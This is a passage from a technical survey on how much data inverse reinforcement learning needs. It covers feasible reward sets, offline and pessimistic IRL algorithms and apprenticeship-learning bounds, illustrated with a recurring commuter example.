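These simulations all use a low discount factor, γ = 0.1, so they can't show whether the number of observations the SVM actually needs rises with γ as steeply as the upper bound does. At this value, the next step carries nine tenths of the discounted weight of all future steps. The demonstrator therefore barely plans ahead, and the constraint vectors are almost the same as the differences between rows of transition probabilities. The most pessimistic part of the bound, the build-up of errors over many future steps, has little effect here.

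As in the theorem, the program in the simulations is given the demonstrator's policy, and all the data come from an explorer who tries every action at random. The simulations are therefore a reasonable test of the theorem, but not of learning from demonstrations.

A reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's 2019 paper complained that the three experiments were similar and small, and asked for larger, more realistic tasks such as grid worlds, Atari games or navigation. The published version compares more methods than the preprint, and the 2021 paper adds the lower bound to the graphs, but the main experiments in both still have at most seven states. In a grid world, an action usually affects only which neighbouring square comes next, and the reward may be many steps away. Such a task would need a much higher discount factor γ, and would test the dependence on γ, which the random MDPs barely test.

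## How much data does it take to learn every compatible reward?

An observer can try to estimate the whole feasible reward set instead of the single reward the SVM returns. The estimate then has to be accurate for every compatible reward at once, and Metelli and colleagues worked out how many observations this takes.

Their setting differs a little from Komanduru and Honorio's. The agent acts for a fixed horizon of H steps, and later rewards count in full. The reward lies between −1 and 1 and can depend on the state, the action and the step. The transition probabilities can also change from step to step. There are S states and A actions, and the observer has a generative model.

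### A formula for the whole set

Ng and Russell's inequalities test whether a given reward is compatible. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* turned the test into a formula that generates all the compatible rewards. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) adapted the formula to a finite horizon in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

To derive it, let V(s) be the value of state s under the demonstrator's policy at the current step, and V′(s′) the value of state s′ at the next step. Taking action a in state s is worth

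r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V′(s′).

If the policy is optimal, this equals V(s) for an action that the demonstrator takes. For any other action it falls short of V(s) by some amount c(s, a), which is at least zero. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = −c(s, a) + V(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V′(s′),

where c(s, a) is zero for the actions she takes. The reverse also holds. If we pick any numbers for V and any non-negative penalties c, the formula gives a reward under which her policy is optimal. We can check this by working backwards from the last step, after which all values are zero. The only further restriction is that the rewards stay between −1 and 1.

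Suppose the commuter makes one choice at the junction and then collects a reward that depends on where she ends up: 1 for the office, −1 for the queue and 0 for the junction. The expected next value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the motorway and 0.5 for the back streets. If we set V(junction) to 0.6, the formula gives the motorway an immediate reward of 0 and the back streets 0.1 − c. She may therefore get a reward of up to 0.1 just from driving the back streets and still be right to take the motorway.

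To use the formula, an observer has to estimate only the transition probabilities and which actions the demonstrator avoids. The V terms can take any values because they are a form of potential shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

### When is an estimated set accurate?

Metelli and colleagues measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one. For each reward in the true set, find the nearest reward in the estimated set, and note the largest of these distances. Then swap the two sets and do the same again. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results. (The distance between two rewards is their largest difference for any state, action and step.)

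Both directions matter because an estimate can satisfy one and still be useless. An estimate containing every conceivable reward would include a neighbour of each true reward, and one containing only the zero reward would include only compatible rewards.

If the distance is at most ε, the estimated set contains at least one reward that, when used for planning, gives a policy that loses at most 2Hε under the demonstrator's own reward. But the observer still doesn't know which reward in the set that is.

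The formula shows why good estimates of the transition probabilities lead to a good estimate of the set. If we take a compatible reward, keep its V and c, and replace the true probabilities P with the estimates P̂, we get a reward that is compatible with the estimated problem. It differs from the old one by Σ (P − P̂)V′, which is at most H times the sum of the absolute errors in the corresponding row of probabilities. Let η be the largest such difference. Some of the new rewards may lie outside the range from −1 to 1, but dividing them all by 1 + η brings them back without affecting which actions are optimal. In total, the reward has moved by at most 2η/(1 + η). The same argument works in the other direction, so the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2η.

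For example, if the observer estimates the back streets' chance of success at 0.52 instead of 0.5, the limit on how pleasant they can be falls from 0.1 to 0.08.

### The number of observations

With a known policy, Metelli and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs a number of observations of order

(H³SA/ε²) (log(1/δ) + S).

They also show that uniform sampling, which observes every action in every state at every step equally often, needs no more data than this, up to logarithmic factors.

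The observer has to estimate separate transition probabilities for each of the SAH combinations of a state, an action and a step. An error in those probabilities can affect up to H later steps, so they have to be accurate to about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² observations per combination. Multiplying this by the H in SAH gives the factor of H³. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the observer can pool the data from different steps, and H³ becomes H².

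The S inside the brackets appears because the estimate has to work for every compatible reward. The values V′ of the next states can be close to H or −H in any pattern, and there are 2^S patterns. For one fixed pattern, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement proportional to log(1/δ). Adding up the failure probabilities over all the patterns changes this to log(2^S/δ), which is about 0.7 S + log(1/δ). The SVM avoids the S term because it measures rewards by their L1 norm. A reward with an L1 norm of 1 is a weighted average of rewards that are 1 or −1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, so checking the n states one by one is enough, and this adds only log n to the bound.

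The earlier papers by Metelli's group and by Lindner, Krause and Ramponi have bounds proportional to SA instead of S²A. Metelli and colleagues explain that this is because those papers compare the sets of compatible rewards only at a reference reward chosen from each.

For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula without its constants gives 40 million × (4.6 + 10), or about 580 million observations. Uniform sampling, with its actual constants included, stops after at most about 51 billion. Collecting that many would take 14 hours in a simulator that produced a million transitions per second. Even then, the guarantee only limits the planning loss to 2Hε = 4, when total rewards can range from −20 to 20. Reducing that limit to 1 would take 16 times as many observations.

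Uniform sampling does have a practical advantage over the SVM approach, whose guarantee depends on the unknown margin β. After each round, the observer computes an error bound from the number of observations so far and stops when the bound falls below ε. The bound holds for all rounds at once, so repeated checking doesn't add to the risk of failure.

If the policy is unknown, a demonstrator who alternates between equally good actions is harder to learn from than one who always does the same thing. Suppose she takes some action only 1% of the time. An observer who misses it will allow rewards under which that action is terrible, although she must consider it as good as her usual one. This puts the estimated set at a distance of at least 1 from the true one. The observer must see her act in a given state 459 times to have a 99% chance of seeing such an action there. Metelli and colleagues therefore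 assume a known minimum probability for every action she uses, and prove that no number of observations is enough without such a minimum.

### Biased coins and loaded dice

The lower bound comes from two families of problems, one for each term in the brackets.

In the biased-coin family, every action leads permanently to one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability, except that one action, in one state at one step, may lead to the right-hand room with probability ½ + x. The demonstrator never takes that action. If there is no exception, her own action must have at least as high an immediate reward as any other. If there is one, and she gets 1 per step on the left and −1 on the right, the exceptional action can have a higher immediate reward than hers, by up to 2x times the number of remaining steps, and still be the worse choice. The two feasible sets are therefore about xH apart,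 and the observer has to detect a bias of about 2ε/H. That takes about H² log(1/δ)/ε² trials for every combination of state, action and step, because the exception could be anywhere.

The other family resembles Komanduru and Honorio's loaded dice. The demonstrator's action leads to a large group of next states with equal probability. Each other action makes half of those states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of clearly different patterns grows exponentially with S, so finding the right one takes information proportional to S, and each observed next state provides very little. Every combination of state, action and step has its own pattern, so the observer can't pool observations across combinations as he could in Komanduru and Honorio's family.

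These arguments settle how the number of observations needed grows, but not how large it is. For the problem with 10 states, the biased-coin argument shows that at least about 209,000 observations are necessary, while 51 billion are sufficient. (The dice construction doesn't apply here because it needs at least 34 states.) So bounds described as "matching up to logarithmic factors" can still differ by a factor of about 250,000 in a small problem.

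### When a tiny error moves the set a long way

The continuity argument relied on rewards that can depend on the action and the step. Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which an extra restriction on the reward makes the argument fail.

The simplest restriction is to state-only rewards, as in Ng and Russell's program and the SVM. Suppose action 1 leads to a state G with probability ½ + x and otherwise to a state B, while action 2 leads to each with probability ½. The demonstrator takes action 1, so G is worth at least as much as B. If the observer estimates that action 1 leads to G with probability ½ − x, he concludes that B is worth at least as much as G. The reward with 1 for G and −1 for B is in the true set, and the nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both. The sets are therefore at least 1 apart, however small x is.

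If the reward can depend on the action, the observer's mistake does much less damage. He can keep 1 for G and −1 for B and explain the choice of action 1 by giving it an immediate reward 2x higher than that of action 2. State-only rewards don't allow this adjustment.

Requiring the reward to be the same at every step can also remove that room. In the second example, the demonstrator takes one action at the first step and the other at the last. Her last choice limits how much extra reward the observer can assign to the action she took first.

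The third example requires a margin, so that the demonstrator's action beats the alternative by at least some fixed amount. Let action 1 lead to G with probability 0.51 and action 2 with probability 0.5, and suppose the agent stays where it lands for 100 further steps. The largest possible margin at the first step is 4: up to 2 from the immediate rewards, and 0.01 × 2 × 100 = 2 from the difference in where the agent ends up. Now require a margin of 4. If the observer estimates 0.5 for action 1, no reward can achieve more than 2 and the estimated set is empty. If he estimates 0.49, the set isn't empty, but it contains only rewards with the values of G and B reversed, at the maximum distance of 2. (The published example describes the set as empty in the second case, but the reversed reward fits.)

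Neither example contradicts Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee for the SVM, even though the SVM uses state-only rewards and requires a margin. The guarantee covers finding one compatible reward, not the distance between sets, and it assumes enough data for the true margin β. In the state-only example, if we count only the next step, the constraint vector is (x, −x) for G and B, and β is x. The theorem requires an error of at most β/2 = x/2 in each entry. Changing the estimate from ½ + x to ½ − x is an error of 2x, four times that limit, so the SVM gets the direction of the inequality right when it has enough data for its margin.

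The examples show that no single sample size works for the state-only feasible set in every problem. For any number of observations, x can be so small that we can hardly tell ½ + x from ½ − x. The bound therefore has to depend on something like β, as the SVM's does. Action-dependent rewards allow a bound without β, but they can also make any deterministic policy optimal, so the set is easier to estimate partly because assuming optimality rules out less.

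### Large state spaces

A bound that grows with S² is impractical for a robot with billions of possible states. Reinforcement learning researchers often deal with this by assuming a linear MDP, in which d known features describe every state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. The data needed for ordinary reinforcement learning then depends on d instead of S.

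Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the number of observations of the demonstrator's actions needed to learn the feasible set must still grow in proportion to S, even if she is deterministic and the observer can ask what she does in any state.

For example, suppose a delivery driver starts each day in one of 10,000 towns, chosen at random, and takes either the toll road or the free road. The features of the two roads are the same in every town. If she always takes the toll road, it must be at least as good as the free road. If she takes the free road in just one town, the two must be equally good, because the same weights apply everywhere. Her choice in a single town can therefore change the whole feasible set, and the observer can't rule out an exception until he has checked nearly all the towns.

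Here, learning the policy takes more data than learning the transition probabilities. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that, when the observer already knows the policy, needs about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, up to logarithmic factors, with no dependence on S.

### Degrees of compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. They define the non-compatibility of a reward as the value that the demonstrator would be losing if that reward were her own:

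(best achievable value under r) − (value of her policy under r).

Rewards in the feasible set have a non-compatibility of zero. If a reward makes the toll road better than the free road by 1, and the driver takes the free road in one of 10,000 towns, the reward's non-compatibility is only 0.0001, so the observer can miss that town with little harm.

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who is offered a muffin, a cake and a bowl of soup and always takes the muffin.

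| | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three candidates, even though candidate 1 is nearly right and candidate 2 is badly wrong. Non-compatibility gives candidate 1 a lower score than candidate 2. But candidate 3 gets the same score as candidate 1 despite reversing her opinions of cake and soup, because her choice of the muffin isn't evidence of how she ranks the other options. An agent that planned with candidate 3 would serve her the soup. So a low score means that she does well by the standards of the candidate reward, but an agent optimising that reward may still do badly by hers.

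Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using any reward. Given a reward to assess, it estimates the best achievable value from the exploration data and the demonstrator's value from her trajectories. It accepts the reward if the first value exceeds the second by less than a threshold. If the estimated difference is accurate to within ε and the threshold is also ε, it accepts every fully compatible reward and none with a non-compatibility above 2ε.

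In a linear MDP, CATY-IRL needs about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, plus the same order of exploration as the algorithm that knows the policy. Neither number depends on S. With finitely many states and no linear structure, CATY-IRL needs about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration to assess any possible reward, and Lazzati and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The formula looks the same as for the feasible set, but it counts whole episodes of H steps, and ε is an error in total value instead of in a single reward. If the observer only wants to assess a few rewards listed in advance, the S inside the brackets disappears.

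Lazzati and colleagues prove the same order of sample complexity for exploring an environment well enough to plan for any reward specified later, a task that involves no demonstrations. So most of the exploration in this kind of IRL goes into learning how the environment works, and an observer who had already done that for another purpose could reuse the data. They didn't test CATY-IRL in experiments, and they acknowledge that assuming a linear MDP is too restrictive for many real applications.

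*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to demonstrators whose losses lie within a known range, which takes the same order of exploration. It also extends the method to fixed datasets, where the answer depends on the data's coverage as well.

### The average compatible reward

Even with a perfect estimate of the set of compatible rewards, an agent still needs a way to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded part of the set. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the agent can find this policy by planning with a single reward, the average of the rewards in that part, which they call the reward centroid.

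The centroid turns out to be very simple, and the formula for the feasible set (which has the same form with discounting) shows why. Lazzati and Metelli bound the values V and the penalties c instead of the rewards themselves, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share of the possibilities. The values are then as likely to be positive as negative, so the V terms average to zero. The penalty is zero for the demonstrator's action and averages to the same positive number for every action she avoids. After rescaling, the centroid is

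- 1 for the action she takes in a state she visits
- 0 for any other action in that state
- 1/A for every action in a state she never visits, where any of the A actions could be the optimal one.

This reward doesn't involve the transition probabilities at all, so the observer can compute it from demonstrations alone. He only has to see every state that she ever visits. If there are ten of them and the rarest appears in 5% of her trajectories, about 140 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with probability 99%. (The theorem assumes that each trajectory has at least as many steps as there are states.)

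The average reward takes few observations to learn because it contains little information beyond what the commuter did. In the states she visits, it is the earlier recipe of 0 for her action and −1 for any other, plus a constant, so under this reward she should stay on the motorway whatever the council does to the traffic lights. Unlike plain copying, it also gives an agent in an unfamiliar place a reason to return to states the demonstrator visited. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid-world simulations, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment, but the resulting policies still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. If all we know about someone's goals comes from her behaviour in one environment, averaging over every compatible reward mostly leads to imitation.

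### Bounds from 2026

Two papers from May 2026 use more information about the demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a known environment and estimate the weights of the reward's known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories, so quadrupling the data halves the error, as it does for the feasible set. This measure counts errors only to the extent that they affect behaviour, and it concerns a single list of weights. Their error bounds still apply to the best-fitting weights if the demonstrator doesn't randomise in the way they assume.

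Kim and colleagues keep the feasible set but combine several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, so adding more can only shrink the set of rewards that fit them all. Their theorems bound how far this set can be from the set for an ideal demonstrator. The theorems assume that each demonstrator's long-run behaviour is known, so the bounds depend on who the demonstrators are and not on the number of observations of each.

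## What can be learned from the demonstrator's own trajectories alone?

The bounds for the feasible set assume the observer can try any action in any state. Often the observer has only a log of what the demonstrator did, and a competent demonstrator rarely shows what bad actions lead to. Each Bellman inequality compares her action with one she avoids, so it depends on transition probabilities that her trajectories don't reveal.

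If rewards depend only on the state and the observer doesn't know where avoided actions, such as taking the commuter's back streets, would lead, the demonstrator's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Take any reward function and work out the value of each state under her policy. The log is consistent with an environment where every action she avoids leads straight to the state with the lowest value. In that environment her policy is optimal, because the expected next value of her own action can't be below the lowest value, so no avoided action is better.

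Very few rewards are certain to be compatible with the commuter's behaviour, because the back streets might lead to the best place. The motorway takes her to either the queue or the office, so it is certain to be optimal only if those two are equally good and the junction is no better. To be certain of a reward, the observer would have to assume that she likes queueing as much as being at the office.

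In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues use a two-step example to prove that even unlimited data from the demonstrator can't always determine how much she loses under a candidate reward. From the starting state, her action leads to state 1. The other action leads to state 2 with an unknown probability q, and otherwise to state 1. The candidate reward is 1 in the starting state and in state 2, and 0 in state 1. Under this reward, she loses nothing if q is 0 and loses 1 if q is 1, but her trajectories are the same in both cases because she never takes the other action. Lazzati and colleagues therefore give each reward a best and a worst non-compatibility, which are the smallest and largest losses that fit the data (0 and 1 in this example).

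### Planning with a reward that is too low

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, assume the worst about whatever the data don't cover, an approach called pessimism. Their observer has a log of K episodes, each H steps long, from either the demonstrator or someone else. If the log comes from someone else, the observer also learns, for each state in it, either what the demonstrator would do there or whether the logged action is one she might take.

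Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), starts from the formula that builds every compatible reward out of values V and penalties c. It replaces the transition probabilities with observed frequencies and penalises the actions that the demonstrator doesn't seem to use. Then it subtracts a safety margin from the reward for each action, with a larger margin for actions that appear less often in the log.

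In the one-choice version of the commuter's problem, the motorway is worth 0.6, and the immediate reward for driving the back streets can be as high as 0.1. But an observer with no data on the back streets has to allow that they might always lead to the office, which is worth 1, so the highest reward he can safely give them is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

To measure accuracy, Zhao and colleagues choose an evaluation policy, such as the demonstrator's own. Two rewards are close if, at every step, the policy's expected remaining reward is nearly the same under both, averaged over the states it visits. The distance that Metelli and colleagues use counts every state equally, and no log can guarantee accuracy in a state it never reaches. The estimate is accurate to within ε if, for every V and c, the true and estimated rewards built from that V and c are at most ε apart. This is at least as strict as a Hausdorff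 distance based on the same comparison, which can match each reward with any reward in the other set.

Closeness on the demonstrator's policy isn't enough for planning. An estimated reward could give the commuter 5 for driving the back streets, and the value of always taking the motorway would stay the same. The distance would be zero, but an agent that planned with this reward would take the back streets. RLP therefore also guarantees, with high probability, that the estimated reward r̂ is nowhere higher than the true reward r. If π is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the best policy under r̂, then

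value of π̂ under r ≥ value of π̂ under r̂ ≥ value of π under r̂ ≥ value of π under r − ε.

The first step holds because r̂ is never above r, the second because π̂ is optimal under r̂, and the third because the two rewards are close on π. The agent therefore loses at most ε under the demonstrator's true reward. As with the feasible set, the observer doesn't know which V and c correspond to the demonstrator's reward, so the guarantee holds only if he happens to pick the right ones.

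### How many episodes the log needs

The required number of episodes depends on the log's coverage, which Zhao and colleagues measure with a concentrability coefficient:

C* = (1/HS) Σ d_eval(s, a)/d_log(s, a).

The sum runs over all steps, states and actions. At each step, d_eval is the probability that the evaluation policy is in state s and takes action a, and d_log is the same probability for the policy that produced the log. Suppose the evaluation policy always takes the motorway, but the drivers in the log take it only once in ten trips. The motorway then adds 10 to the sum. If they never take it, C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, however much data there is.

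For small ε, RLP needs a number of episodes of order

H⁴SC* log N/ε²,

where log N measures how many candidate value functions V the observer considers. For a list of ten it is log 10, and for all possible value functions it is roughly proportional to S.

A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Values can be as large as H, so the error in the reward for an action seen n times is about H√(log N/n). In K episodes, the log contains about K d_log examples of each action in each state at each step. We weight the errors by how often the evaluation policy meets them, add them up and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

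Σ d_eval H√(log N/(K d_log)) ≤ H√(log N/K) · √(Σ d_eval) · √(Σ d_eval/d_log).

The first sum on the right is H, because the probabilities add up to 1 at each step. The second is HSC* by definition. The total error is therefore at most about H²√(SC* log N/K), and setting this equal to ε gives the formula.

If the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's and the rewards lie between −1 and 1, H³ replaces H⁴. The calculation above allows a variance of H² at each of H steps, H³ in total, but the variances along one policy's episodes add up to at most about H².

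When all the data come from the demonstrator, Zhao and colleagues set C* to 1, which gives H³S log N/ε². That value of C* is right if she always does the same thing in the same situation, but if she mixes three equally good actions in every situation, their definition makes C* equal to 3.

For a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, the theorem asks for about 9.6 million of her episodes to achieve ε = 1 for every possible value function, leaving out constants and minor logarithms. If the observer considers only ten value functions, it asks for about 390,000. (About half of each figure comes from a second term in the theorem, which grows only as 1/ε.)

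The observer also has to learn the demonstrator's policy from the log. Because a rarely used action is easy to miss, the general bound includes a term of order H²SC*/(Δε), where Δ is the smallest probability of any action she uses. This term disappears if someone tells the observer whether each logged action is one she might take. It also disappears when the evaluation policy is her own, because actions she rarely takes have little effect on her episodes. A milder term, proportional to the number of actions, replaces it.

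Zhao and colleagues also prove that, on a certain family of problems, no method can succeed with probability 2/3 without at least on the order of H²SC* min(S, A)/ε² episodes. This bound depends on C* and ε in the same way as the upper bound, so in the worst case a better algorithm can't make up for poor coverage. The two bounds differ more in how they depend on the horizon and the number of states. For the problem with 10 states, they differ by a factor of about 800, ignoring constants. Zhao and colleagues attribute the min(S, A) to technicalities in their construction and don't know whether it could be replaced by S.

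Apart from log N, the upper bound resembles those for standard reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where the reward is given. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning in this setting. That is fair for planning in the same environment. But if all the data come from the demonstrator, every action she avoids gets the largest possible deduction, so an agent that plans with the estimated reward will mostly do what she did, which it could have achieved by copying her.

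### Bracketing the feasible set

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) look for two sets of rewards, one inside the feasible set and one containing it, instead of a single low estimate for each V and c. They require the demonstrator's policy to be optimal only from the usual starting point, so the observer doesn't have to know what she would do in states she never reaches. The observer still needs the transition probabilities of the actions she avoids.

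Many transition models can agree on everything the log covers and differ elsewhere. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards compatible under all of these models, and the super-feasible set contains the rewards compatible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between the two. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest such sets anyone can learn from the log, and that all three sets are equal if the log covers everything.

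Suppose we know everything about the one-choice problem except where the back streets lead and how much the commuter likes driving them. The table shows the limits on the immediate reward for driving them.

| Evidence about the back streets | Certainly compatible up to | Possibly compatible up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 trips, 50 of which reached the office | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 |

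The limit of 1.6 in the first row applies if the back streets always lead to the queue. The second row uses Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence and assumes that unsuccessful trips end at the junction.

Lazzati and colleagues offer two algorithms. Both use the demonstrator's trajectories to find which states she visits and what she does there, and a second log, from a policy that may explore more, to estimate transition probabilities. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) treats the observed frequencies as exact wherever it has data. It can't list infinitely many rewards, so it checks one candidate at a time. It calculates the highest and lowest possible values of each action, allowing any probabilities for transitions the data doesn't cover, and uses these bounds to test the inequalities in the states she visits. The time needed to check each candidate grows as HS²A.

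IRLO's demand for demonstrations doesn't depend on ε, because she never randomises and one visit to each state is enough. To find a state that she visits once in a thousand episodes, with probability 99%, he needs about 4,600 of them. The second log has to be larger, of order

H³Z log(1/δ) (S + log(1/δ))/ε²

trajectories, where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that it covers. It also needs enough trajectories to include each of these combinations at least once. Here ε limits the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets. The distance between two rewards weights differences by how often the log visits each state and action, and counts the largest difference wherever the log has no data.

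With a finite log, IRLO's sets can be wrong in either direction. If 55 of the 100 trips had reached the office, IRLO would have put the limit at 0.05 and excluded some compatible rewards. With 45 successes, the limit would have been 0.15, and IRLO would have accepted some incompatible rewards. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, as in the second row of the table. With high probability, its inner set contains only compatible rewards, and its outer set contains every compatible reward.

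Checking a reward against every plausible model at once is hard to compute, so PIRLO makes a separate worst-case assumption for each side of the inequality, even if no single model fits both. This makes the inner set smaller and the outer set larger, so the bracket still holds. The bound gains a term that grows as H⁶ and is inversely proportional to the lowest frequency at which any of the demonstrator's choices appears in the second log. Lazzati and colleagues don't prove a lower bound, so this term may come from their proof rather than from the problem itself.

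PIRLO is useful for checking a reward produced by another method. It can accept the reward, reject it or find the data inconclusive. The SVM's check on the norm of its reward can accept a reward or be inconclusive, but it cannot reject one.

### When the observer has only her data

Lazzati and colleagues call their result for this case "a bitter lesson". If the log contains only the demonstrator's actions, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives her action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. An avoided action might lead to the most valuable next state, so her action is certain to be optimal only if

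reward for her action + average next value ≥ reward for the alternative + highest next value.

An average can't exceed the highest value, so the reward for the demonstrator's action must be at least as high as the reward for the alternative. This excludes any explanation in which she gives up something pleasant now for something better later, such as a commuter who enjoys the back streets but takes the motorway to get to work on time. If the observer learns where an alternative leads, and it differs from where her own action leads, some rewards that involve this kind of trade-off are certain to be compatible with her behaviour.

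Lazzati and colleagues criticise Zhao and colleagues' approach because it makes the demonstrator's policy only approximately optimal, and only if the logged behaviour stays close enough to hers. They point out that an observer who sees only her actions can always construct a reward that makes her exactly optimal, by giving 0 to her actions and −1 to all others. This is true, but constructing the reward this way amounts to behaviour cloning. Without other data, neither approach gives the observer much reason to prefer a reward to a copy of her policy.

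### Exploring and asking

An observer who can act in the environment can find out where the avoided actions lead. Zhao and colleagues study an observer who chooses his own actions in each episode and learns what the demonstrator would do in each state he reaches. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Exploration, first looks for a way of exploring that visits every state and action reasonably often, compared with how often any policy could visit it. It then explores this way to collect a log, which it passes to RLP.

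The number of episodes needed is of order

H⁴SA log N/ε²,

which is the earlier bound with the number of actions A in place of C*. An observer who tries all A actions equally often in a state takes each of them only 1/A of the time, so he needs about A times as many visits as someone interested in a single action. States that are hard to reach don't add a further factor, because no policy visits them often and errors there do little harm. The accuracy guarantee is also stronger, since it holds for every evaluation policy at once. The lower bound for this setting is of order H³SA min(S, A)/ε², so when there are at least as many actions as states, the two differ only by a factor of H and logarithms.

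These formulas describe how the requirement grows when ε is extremely small. The theorem assumes that ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, so that the initial search takes few episodes compared with the rest. For 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 20, this limit is about 10⁻²², and the formula then gives more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. The theorem shows that exploration can replace the coverage condition, but it doesn't indicate how long a real observer would have to explore.

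Exploration can also be dangerous. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues give the examples of damaging a helicopter and harming other people on the road. Exploration requires more of the demonstrator too, because she has to say what she would do in situations she normally tries to avoid.

### Equal performance with the wrong reward

From the demonstrator's own trajectories, the observer can estimate how well she does under any given reward, but not how well someone else could do. The observer adds up what she would have earned in each episode and takes the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,800 episodes of 20 steps are enough, regardless of the number of states, to estimate her expected total to within 1 for each of ten candidate rewards between −1 and 1, with probability 95%.

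Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, relies on this. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the k known features lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of their weights add up to at most 1. The value of a policy π is w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) lists the policy's expected discounted feature totals, called feature expectations. If two policies' feature expectations are within ε of each other in Euclidean distance, their values therefore differ by at most ε for every permitted w.

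Their algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the policies on the list then has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, and the apprentice follows this mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run.

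The weights in each round are used only to find the next policy, so they can be wrong without affecting the guarantee. For example, the SVM with an L1 norm gave the commuter a reward of −2 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. An apprentice that plans with this reward takes the motorway and spends as much time in the queue and at the office as she does. It therefore does exactly as well as she does by her own standards, however she feels about queues.

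Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

trajectories of the demonstrator are enough. Each discounted feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If half of ε is set aside for estimation error, each of the k averages has to be accurate to ε/(2√k), so that the Euclidean length of the whole error is at most ε/2. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all k features, then gives the formula.

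One of their test worlds is a grid of 128 × 128 squares with 64 features, one for each block of 16 × 16 squares, and a discount factor of 0.99. The largest possible value is 100. The bound requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 of the demonstrator's value with 95% probability, and this number would be the same for a grid of a million squares with 64 features.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduce this number by removing the factor k outside the logarithm. Their weights add up to 1, so an error of ε in every feature changes the value by at most ε, however many features there are. For the same accuracy with 64 features, their bound is about 14,000 trajectories. They believe this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

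An apprentice that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations performs about as well as she does, even when she performs badly. Syed and Schapire's main contribution is a guarantee under which the apprentice can do better. They treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a mixture of policies and an opponent then chooses the weights under which that mixture does worst relative to the demonstrator. They assume that the observer knows which features are good and which are bad. If some route has both less queueing and earlier arrivals than the demonstrator's, the apprentice can take it without knowing which of the two matters more to her. The apprentice's value is at least the demonstrator's plus v* − ε, where v*, the value of the game, is never negative.

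Apprenticeship learning does not solve the problem of unobserved actions, because both algorithms take the transition probabilities as given when searching for the best policy, though Syed and Schapire sketch an extension to unknown ones. The features also have to include what the demonstrator cares about. If the commuter dislikes tunnels and no feature records them, an apprentice could match all her feature totals on a route full of tunnels. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss grows in proportion to the part of the reward the features miss.

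The guarantee also applies only to the environment where she gave the demonstrations, so it would no longer hold if the council removed the traffic lights.

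## What does optimal behaviour leave undetermined, even with unlimited data?

More data removes only some of an observer's uncertainty about a reward. If the office is worth 1 and the junction 0, the commuter's habit of taking the motorway is optimal for any queue reward of −1.5 or more. That limit depends on how often the back streets lead to the office. An observer who has driven them about 4,600 times knows this probability to within 0.02, with 95% confidence. If he knows everything else, he can place the limit between −1.69 and −1.32. A hundred times as many trips would narrow this range to between −1.52 and −1.48. This statistical error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but even if he knew the limit exactly, every queue reward above it would still fit her behaviour.

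### Four changes to the reward that optimal behaviour can't reveal

Even if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy, at least four kinds of change to the reward leave that policy optimal.

**Positive scaling.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

Adding a constant c to every state's reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, so the differences in value between policies stay the same.

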